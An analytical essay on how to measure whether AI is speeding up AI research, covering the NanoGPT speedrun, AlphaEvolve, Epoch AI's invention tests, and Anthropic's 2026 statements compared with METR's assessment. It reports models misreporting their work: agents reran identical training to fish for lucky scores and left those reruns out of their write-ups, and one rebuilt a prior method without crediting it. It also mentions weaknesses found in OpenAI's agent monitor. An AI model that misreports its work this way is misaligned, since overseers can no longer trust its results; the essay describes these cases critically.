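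None of the 14 measures gives the elasticities directly, but the share of research spending that goes to compute offers an indirect estimate. In the simple production function, a company that divides its research budget optimally will spend on labour and compute in proportion to λ and μ, so a company that spends 60% on compute probably has an elasticity for compute of about 0.6. Under this function, the share should stay constant even if AI makes labour much cheaper. If it rises, one explanation is that σ is below 1 and chips are becoming the bottleneck, but Chan and colleagues list others, including larger training runs, changes in chip prices and waste. Chips that run AI agents are also hard to classify, because the agents do the work of labour but their cost counts as compute.

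Anthropic has released more data than most companies, including the staff poll, the code counts and Claude's share of research work, but nearly all of it concerns u. Tom's Hardware observed that Anthropic's June report on AI building itself doesn't break down recent gains into AI help, compute, data and human research. Without matching figures for H and X, a long record of u can show that AI is helping more each quarter, but not how much of the acceleration remains after accounting for staff and compute.

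Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give governments the compute split and the spending share in confidence instead of publishing them, perhaps for release as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would not help anyone judge whether a particular company had crossed its own threshold. An auditor with access to the company's figures would be more useful for that. Most of the measures also come from the companies themselves, and a company that feared regulation could understate how much AI was doing. Chan and colleagues suggest having outside organisations run the surveys with a standard protocol, which would also make one company's 4× comparable with another's.

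## Tracing individual advances to people or to AI

Estimating a production function requires staff and compute figures that companies keep private. An investigator can do without them by listing the advances that made a new model better than the last one, measuring how much each contributed, and finding out who or what came up with it.

Efficiency gains roughly multiply, so the sizes of different advances can be compared on a logarithmic scale. Suppose three advances cut the compute needed for a given score by factors of 2, 1.6 and 1.25, or 4 in total, and an AI agent found the last one. AI then supplied ln 1.25 / ln 4, or 16%, of the year's progress. Its share of an increase in the rate of progress can be much larger. If the company achieved a 3-fold gain the year before without any help from AI, yearly progress rose from ln 3 to ln 4, and the AI advance accounts for 78% of that rise. The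 investigator therefore has to trace the advances of both years.

### Anthropic's interviews

In April 2026, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify to explain the bend in its capability trend at Mythos Preview. They confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time, and Anthropic concluded that the gains came from human research. It calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to back up in public, because the research details are sensitive.

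The published account doesn't give the number of advances, the size of each, or the share of the jump they explain together. If the identified gains make up 90% of the jump, the interviews nearly settle whether it came from people or AI. If they make up half, the rest could have come from many small improvements that AI helped with. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail, but its system card doesn't report whether they agreed with the company's conclusion.

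The interview results also depend on what people count as significant help. A researcher who thought of a method and had Claude write the code to test it might reasonably say the advance was human. Inventors also have some stake in how they answer.

Anthropic is probably still right that people came up with the main ideas. The advances behind Mythos Preview must predate late February 2026, when staff got the model, and Anthropic later rated Claude as leading less than 1% of its research work that month.

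In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, several people said the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the credit became unclear once Anthropic looked at the full timeline.

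Anthropic briefly concedes that looking only at positive claims introduces some selection bias, but this bias matters more than the concession suggests. If AI did 30% of the work on each of ten advances, and people's first impressions of its share ranged from 10% to 50%, staff would announce the cases that looked like 50%, and inspection would lower each of those estimates to 30%. Inspection would also raise the 10% estimates to 30%, but nobody would inspect those cases. The announced estimates would therefore fall whether AI's total contribution was large or small. Anthropic's finding is good evidence that first impressions are unreliable, but weak evidence about how much AI helped.

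A fairer check would be to pick advances at random, including ones that everybody attributes to a person, and reconstruct what AI did in each. Recording AI's role during the work would also help, since people quickly forget who suggested what.

### A contest that records every gain

The best public example of tracing is the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed error. Every record comes with its code, a description, and often the paper that inspired it, so anyone can see what the advance was and how much time it saved.

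METR reviewed this history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher rated each record for depth, from shallow changes such as upgrading a software library to breakthroughs that other developers widely adopted. The researcher also recorded whether contestants had imported the idea from a paper or library, substantially adapted existing work, or invented it during the contest.

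Most of the speed-up came from shallow and moderate changes, which made training about 21 times faster. Deeper changes contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times, so inventions supplied about a seventh of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Inventions became more common once contestants had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of those after January 2025. That early invention was the Muon optimiser, which cut training time by 21%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Developers later used Muon in large models such as Kimi K2.

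The official history credits four records between late 2025 and early 2026 each to an AI agent and a human partner. Teams had built all four agents specifically for machine learning research. Locus and Aster rewrote low-level code to run faster, and Hiverge improved how the chips share the work. Station changed the training schedule and noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted.

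Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random will include none about one time in five. METR also points out that nobody knows how much the human partners steered the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used. Failed human attempts are missing from the history too.

Agents have done better since then, and general-purpose ones can now compete. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May when OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on a branch of the contest where entrants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. After the two agents had made about 10,000 runs using 14,000 GPU-hours, Claude needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human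 baseline of 2,990. In June an AI system from the company Recursive cut the main-track record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then compared 18 models over 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and people had by then claimed a record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and the best models did better because they tested more carefully, rerunning borderline results and dropping changes that had stopped helping.

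Cutting off internet access doesn't show that the models came up with these ideas themselves, because the ideas may have been in their training data. Success in the contest also may not carry over to larger models, since the contest uses such a small one. METR (2026) thinks it plausible that agents can solve textbook or toy problems well without being able to improve a leading developer's highly optimised methods.

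### AlphaEvolve and three and a half days

AI has made at least one well-documented advance in the training of a leading model. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions start the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the multiplication code, called a kernel, run 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

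The two figures are consistent. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving means the kernel took about 5% of training time, which is believable for one heavily used operation. Google Cloud gives the same figures, as does a DeepMind researcher in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve*. The gain is also unusually easy to measure, because engineers can time the same training job with the old kernel and the new one.

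To see how much 1% matters, compare it with the usual pace of algorithmic progress. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a 1% saving is worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 2.8 = 365 × 0.01005 / 1.030 ≈ 3.6 days

of progress. At Ho and colleagues' 6-fold a year, it is worth about two days. For AI to double the slower pace by finding improvements of this size, it would need to find about 100 a year, or two every week. Nor could AlphaEvolve have gained much more from this kernel. Removing it entirely would have saved about 5%, or less than three weeks of progress.

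An outsider would count the faster kernel as slightly more training compute, not as algorithmic progress. This matters less in the speedrun, where Gundlach found that the number of operations fell roughly in line with the clock time. Google Cloud also says that AlphaEvolve improved how Google schedules jobs in its data centres, which recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity on average. Training compute that grows 5-fold a year increases by 0.7% in about a day and a half.

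Later systems have made similar gains. TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026, sped up a kernel in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, by more than 15% over the best human versions. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the engineers who set the task as saying that the approach resembled that of the best people, "but executed better". Kernel work like this suits AI because a program can check each attempt in seconds or minutes.

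### Whether agents can invent methods

The Transformer improved efficiency far more than any kernel, so how much AI can speed up progress depends partly on whether agents can invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

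Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. A more generous reading gives 35%, but Sol's method also made training much slower. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol omitted its reruns from its own.

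Anthropic saw the same habit in Mythos Preview. After it had finished optimising a piece of code, the model once ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Anyone tracing advances to AI therefore has to measure the gains again rather than rely on the model's report.

Novelty needs checking too. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention the original, so a reviewer unfamiliar with SDPO could have credited Astra with an invention. Astra still didn't match the paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the full text, so access to the idea evidently wasn't enough to make it work.

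Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a wider range of research skills. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, each with six days and $3,000 of model usage. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

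The agents proposed directions that closely matched those of the human authors, so their ideas were not the main problem. But they dismissed those ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the usage budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats and carried on. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

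Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the question their own way. Still, other tests gave similar results. Before Mythos Preview's release, outside testers found that it could rediscover four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning problem, up from two for Opus 4.6. They listed some of the same weaknesses, including poor judgement of its own ideas and overconfident conclusions. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on 25 research challenges in which agents design their own experiments and measures of success.

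A-EVO-Lab's *A-Evolve Training* offers some evidence on the other side. It describes an automated training loop that detected that its internal score had become misleading, and accepted a change that lowered the score but improved the real target. The developers call this discovery, not just optimisation. The agents in the other tests lacked this kind of judgement, though it concerned how to measure progress rather than a new way to train.

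All of these tests gave agents much less time and compute than a leading developer could, and developers also have stronger models than they release. The results are good evidence that publicly available models in mid-2026 could do most of the engineering but seldom invented valuable training methods on their own. If the same is true inside the companies, a list of important inventions would include few from AI even where AI was doing much of the work.

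### Shared credit

Most advances now involve both people and AI. AlphaEvolve's users must describe the problem, supply a starting program and decide what counts as a good solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out how to steer it towards valid solutions. For the Gemini kernel, people at DeepMind decided which code was worth speeding up. In the optimiser contest, human entrants had overtaken Prime Intellect's agents shortly before the company announced its results. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, says the team restarted the agents and gave them the latest human records.

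OpenAI's best-known example has the same ambiguity. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* credits Sol with post-training Luna from a fairly vague prompt. Kirgis and colleagues describe OpenAI's claim more cautiously, as help that saved researchers multiple weeks, and note that an 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

Dividing credit by who had the idea can miss nearly all of AI's effect. Suppose a researcher has twelve ideas in a quarter and a third of them would work. By hand the researcher can test three, so one succeeds. With AI agents the researcher can test nine, so three succeed. An interviewer would correctly record all three ideas as human, but two of them would have gone untested without AI. Testing on this scale is plausible, since agents set up by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, ran 700 experiments in two days, according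 to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026).

### Many small speed-ups

Some progress consists of changes too small for anyone to claim credit for. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks one stretch of the speedrun contest into 16 changes, with rough estimates of the time each saved. The savings ranged from half a second to 4 seconds and totaled 28 seconds. This breakdown was possible because a run took only a few minutes and the rules required public code. A leading developer can't repeat a full training run to measure each small change, and its engineers merge far more of them.

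Even in the speedrun, chance makes small gains hard to detect. Prime Intellect accepted a claim only if the average of eight runs beat the target by a set margin. Gains also overlap, as they did in the MIT experiments, so their sum is likely to overstate the combined gain. If AI contributes mostly small advances, counting only the large ones will understate its contribution, and adding up every small claim will overstate it.

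### Ideas that people would soon have found

An advance found by AI speeds up progress only by the time it saves. Suppose an agent finds a 10% efficiency gain three months before a person would have. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the company is about 34 days of progress ahead for those three months, and then the lead disappears. An experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find the insights that Mythos Preview rediscovered, so it would have saved roughly that much time if it had found them first. Its advantage would come from finding such insights repeatedly, or when no engineer was free to look.

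The same reasoning applies to advances by people. Even if researchers made every important discovery behind Mythos Preview, a model might have found some of them a few weeks later. A company could test this with Epoch AI's design. Whenever its researchers found a better method, it could give the problem to a model that had never seen the answer and record whether the model found the method and how long it took.

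## Assessments of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

Companies do not publish most of the records that these methods need. For Anthropic, outsiders have partial substitutes in the company's own statements about whether AI has sped up its research and in an assessment by METR, whose staff examined some of the records. Over 2026, Anthropic's statements moved, with one reversal, from saying that AI had not sped up its research towards saying that it soon would.

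### Anthropic's statements from April to November

In April, Anthropic credited human research for Mythos Preview scoring well above the company's trend, and put the progress multiplier below 2. In June it saw no sign that AI help was compounding. But in an essay on AI building itself, published the same month, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's work, and that AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist but might arrive before most institutions were ready.

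Anthropic came closer to giving a number in its August Risk Report. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since "less than two" covers 1.2 as well as 1.97 and the safety policy attaches consequences to 2. Still, a company that suspects its estimate is too high can honestly describe it as below 2.

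At the start of September, Anthropic called the jump at Mythos Preview a one-time event. Later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Mowshowitz mentions a figure of about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a phrase quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). It also told investors that month that it had met the threshold on the basis of models it expected to build. This is a stronger claim, though the two statements seem to differ mainly in how sure the company is of its forecast.

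| Date | Occasion | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Progress above trend because of human research; multiplier below 2 |
| June | Mythos 5 | No sign that AI help is compounding |
| August | Risk Report, public version | Research significantly faster, by less than 2× |
| August | Risk Report, private version | Just under 2×; more than 2× plausible |
| Early September | Mythos 5.1 | A single jump, then the old pace |
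| Late September | Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5× |
| Early November | Share-offering filing | May imminently meet the threshold |

### METR's eleven weeks inside

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the AI speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

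Anthropic could refuse any request, though METR got more than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records for what they can do. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions might lose it access to companies in future. These pressures would tend to make an evaluator gentler on its host, but METR's findings were less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own August report. Chan and Huamani report METR's view that the public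 version "overall understates" the acceleration.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. The large acceleration the team found is somewhat more credible because it was not the result they expected.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth over the following year. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the second period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

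That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit or the assumed shape of the index. The shape matters a great deal, since the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of curve for converting benchmark scores into capability mainly affects estimates of recent progress, because the newest models score near the top of most benchmarks. The usual logistic curve assumes more very hard tasks than a bell curve matched to it around the 50% mark. If a model's score on one benchmark rises from 95% to 98%, the gain is 0.95 units of capability on the logistic curve (with α = 1) but only 0.65 on the bell curve. The logistic estimate is almost 50% larger for the same test results. Older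 models scored in the middle of the range, where the two curves nearly agree, so the choice has little effect on the baseline.

METR also got a much lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is a correction to the baseline and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure is probably misleading. Bot Mutiny's account does not indicate that METR could tell which explanation was right.

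A third difficulty is that a single jump can look like a faster pace. In April, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that had been rising 13.6 points a year. Suppose that the company returned to exactly the old pace afterwards. A straight line fitted through a year of evenly spaced scores, with the jump in the middle, would rise by about

13.6 + 1.5 × 5.8 ≈ 22 points a year

or 1.6 times the old pace. (The 1.5 comes from the way a least-squares line tilts to accommodate a step halfway along.) So the figures of 1.5 and 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the autumn do not by themselves contradict its one-time event, and 1.9 is only moderately above what a jump alone would produce. The case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on the newest unreleased models.

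METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period, though they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, and METR said it might be overstating the acceleration if messier work had not sped up as much.

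### How METR separated AI from chips and staff

METR is most confident in ruling out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. This is the easiest alternative explanation to check with access to company records. To double the pace on its own, compute would have had to grow many times faster than before, and anyone who saw the internal figures would have noticed.

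Staff growth is harder to dismiss as an explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR had headcount data, but the public accounts don't include the numbers. One reason to doubt that hiring explains most of the speed-up is that Anthropic was also hiring quickly during the baseline period. Cotra points out that good ideas become harder to find, so the old pace already depended partly on a steadily growing workforce. Hiring would have had to accelerate a lot to lift progress above the old trend.

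The evidence that AI compensated is mostly testimony. Researchers described trying many more ideas now that AI does the coding. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average estimate in October was a speedup of about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems reasonable.

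From this evidence, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration under way in October 2026, "perhaps" 80%. It called the figure subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus. The 80% applies to the end of the year, not the average over it, because METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mostly from people doing research faster with AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

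| Step in METR's argument | Evidence | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| The AECI rose 1.9× as fast after October 2025 | Benchmark scores of released and unreleased models | Measured, but sensitive to the assumed curve |
| Overall progress is about 2× the old pace (1.3–3×) | The AECI and redacted evidence | Judged by most of the team |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Internal compute data | Checked against data; METR is confident |
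| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | Interviews, staff data and redacted evidence | Judged, with substantial uncertainty |
| No bottleneck is likely within a year | Redacted analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts | Judged |

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still say where a redaction affected a conclusion, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

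The missing estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the greatest loss, because they would not depend on the saturated tests that make the AECI so uncertain. Readers see only the weaker part of METR's case. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying this, and that it publicly made only the argument it had permission to make.

Publishing the evidence without redactions might not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

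Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, publicly defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors, but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." His comments are the closest Anthropic has come to a reply, and he doesn't dispute the doubling in them. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the evidence.

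### The 1.7× multiplier

METR reported a doubled pace of progress and attributed 80% of the speedup to AI, but did not give a progress multiplier. Five days later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR's findings imply that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's figures do give about that multiplier, 1.67 or 1.74 depending on how the share is calculated.

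The 1.7 figure has no error bar of its own and is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's two guesses. The table below uses logarithmic shares. The 44% in the last column is a rival estimate of AI's share, based on an argument about research chips that Karthik Tadepalli made later in November.

| Pace relative to the old trend | Multiplier if AI's share is 80% | Multiplier if AI's share is 44% |
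|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (low end for METR) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4× (all developers' models included) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2× (METR's central guess) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3× (high end for METR) | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Even so, the central figure was very unlikely under the group's own forecasting model. In August, the model's most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues put the new estimate five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

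These forecasts are very sensitive to how fast AI help grew before November. When the group kept only the runs of its model that gave a 1.7× multiplier in November, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2× multiplier in May moved the date later, because the runs filtered only on November usually had AI help growing even faster than from 1.2× to 1.7× over that period, and the extra condition removed the fastest-growing ones.

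### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In her post, she estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Better methods account for only part of progress, so they would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour would be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

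Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a company needs ever more labour to hold its new pace. She thinks the uplift might have to be around 10 after several months of this. She compares that to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and notes that the figure is close to the 12 from the Slack polls.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because other assumptions give different results. With Greenblatt's exponents, if methods supply two thirds of progress and returns do not diminish, an uplift of only about 3.7 produces a 1.7× multiplier. An uplift of 12 would give nearly 3×, which is the top of METR's range for the whole speed-up, including the part that AI did not cause. So either diminishing returns are already severe or staff overrate their gains. If the gap between speed and value in METR's survey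 of technical workers also held at Anthropic, the 12 would fall to between 5.6 and 8, well inside Cotra's range before she adjusts for diminishing returns. The poll is compatible with METR's estimate, but it would also be compatible with many others.

### The objection from research chips

METR is confident only that the compute used for training runs did not cause the acceleration. On 28 November, Tadepalli objected that a company with faster researchers would also give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

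Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article on a site that publishes AI-written summaries, applies the 55 to 45 split between labour and compute in Greenblatt's formula to METR's 80%. This attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained. Tadepalli also cites METR's interviews, in which one researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were.

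This looks like the strongest objection to the 80% figure, because it accepts nearly everything else METR found. METR said it saw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next year, but that doesn't answer the objection, since Tadepalli replies that there is no shortage because Anthropic can keep adding chips.

The strength of the objection depends on whether Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with AI uplift. Tadepalli assumes that each extra chip costs about as much as the last. He concedes that this is probably false, because Anthropic must either buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. But he estimates that the figure for AI would return to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

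METR's figure requires research compute to have grown much less than labour. If labour rose by a factor K and research compute by K^x, AI's share of the combined effect is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x), which is 80% when x is about 0.31. With an uplift of 8, Anthropic would have increased its research compute only 1.9-fold, whereas the optimal increase under the formula is 8-fold. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a leading developer would be that slow to expand its compute after a full year.

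If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the chips' effect also belongs in AI's share, although including it changes the question being asked. METR's published account does not make clear whether its 80% includes this effect. A breakdown of research compute before and after October 2025 would show how much this matters, but Anthropic has not released one.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

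Cotra concludes from METR's findings and the July version of Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's two main findings, a doubled pace and a large AI share, match the policy's two conditions almost exactly. METR was more cautious, calling it only plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold.

The condition on AI's share is probably the easier one to satisfy. The policy requires only plausibility, and 80% clearly meets that standard. Even Tadepalli's 44% might meet it, since AI would still be the largest single cause in his breakdown.

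It is much less clear whether the pace has doubled. The index's central estimate is 1.9 times the baseline pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations. METR suspects that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. If so, the policy would call for comparison with a faster earlier period, and the ratio would fall. But Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Code since early 2025, so the last months of METR's baseline may already include some help from AI. Without that help, the baseline would be lower and the ratio higher.

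Anthropic's "may imminently meet" is therefore a defensible reading of the observed pace. It is harder to defend under the other half of the rule, which counts a doubling the company expects. If a company measures 1.9 and its outside evaluator sees nothing likely to hold it back for a year, it should expect to reach 2 fairly soon, unless it believes the Mythos jump will not repeat. By November, Anthropic and Cotra disagreed mostly about a matter of months.

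### April against November

Anthropic said in April that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, and METR said in November that the pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. The two assessments concern different months, which explains some of the apparent conflict. In April, Anthropic was explaining a jump that came from work done before late February. METR agrees that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies to October. Human researchers could have produced most of the jump at Mythos Preview, and AI could have produced most of the gains that have kept the pace up since.

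The measurements are nearly the same. Anthropic's April chart showed a slope ratio of 1.86 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR got 1.9 with a breakpoint a month earlier and a full year of later models.

Anthropic's own conversion from uplift to progress also gives a similar result. Its April statements imply an elasticity of about 0.19, which converts October's 12× uplift into a progress multiplier of 1.6, close to the AI Futures Project's 1.7. Because the April poll surveyed 130 research staff while the October poll counted emoji, the agreement shows at most that the April reasoning did not rule out the November result.

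Together, the two verdicts imply very fast growth. If AI sped up progress by 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November, the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. Kokotajlo, who expected faster growth than most of his colleagues, had assumed that the gain from AI coding would double every five months. If 3.3 months is implausible, either AI was already helping more in the spring than Anthropic thought, or METR's figures for the autumn are too high.

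The assessments from late summer are harder to reconcile. In September, Anthropic described a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. METR examined the same months and came to lean toward the opposite view after seeing newer unreleased models. The August statement conflicts less with METR's assessment, since the private estimate behind it nearly matched METR's and the disagreement was mostly about how to describe a number just under 2.

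### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for this kind of acceleration, but their published evidence consists mainly of single achievements, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of a smaller model and AlphaEvolve's small reduction in Gemini's training time. Neither example shows how fast the company as a whole is progressing or how much of that pace is due to AI.

METR has also worked inside OpenAI, where it and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported independent evaluators having the same kind of access as employees. An assessment of OpenAI's research speed with that access would show whether Anthropic's doubling is peculiar to Anthropic. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models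 are included, which is some reason to think it might be.
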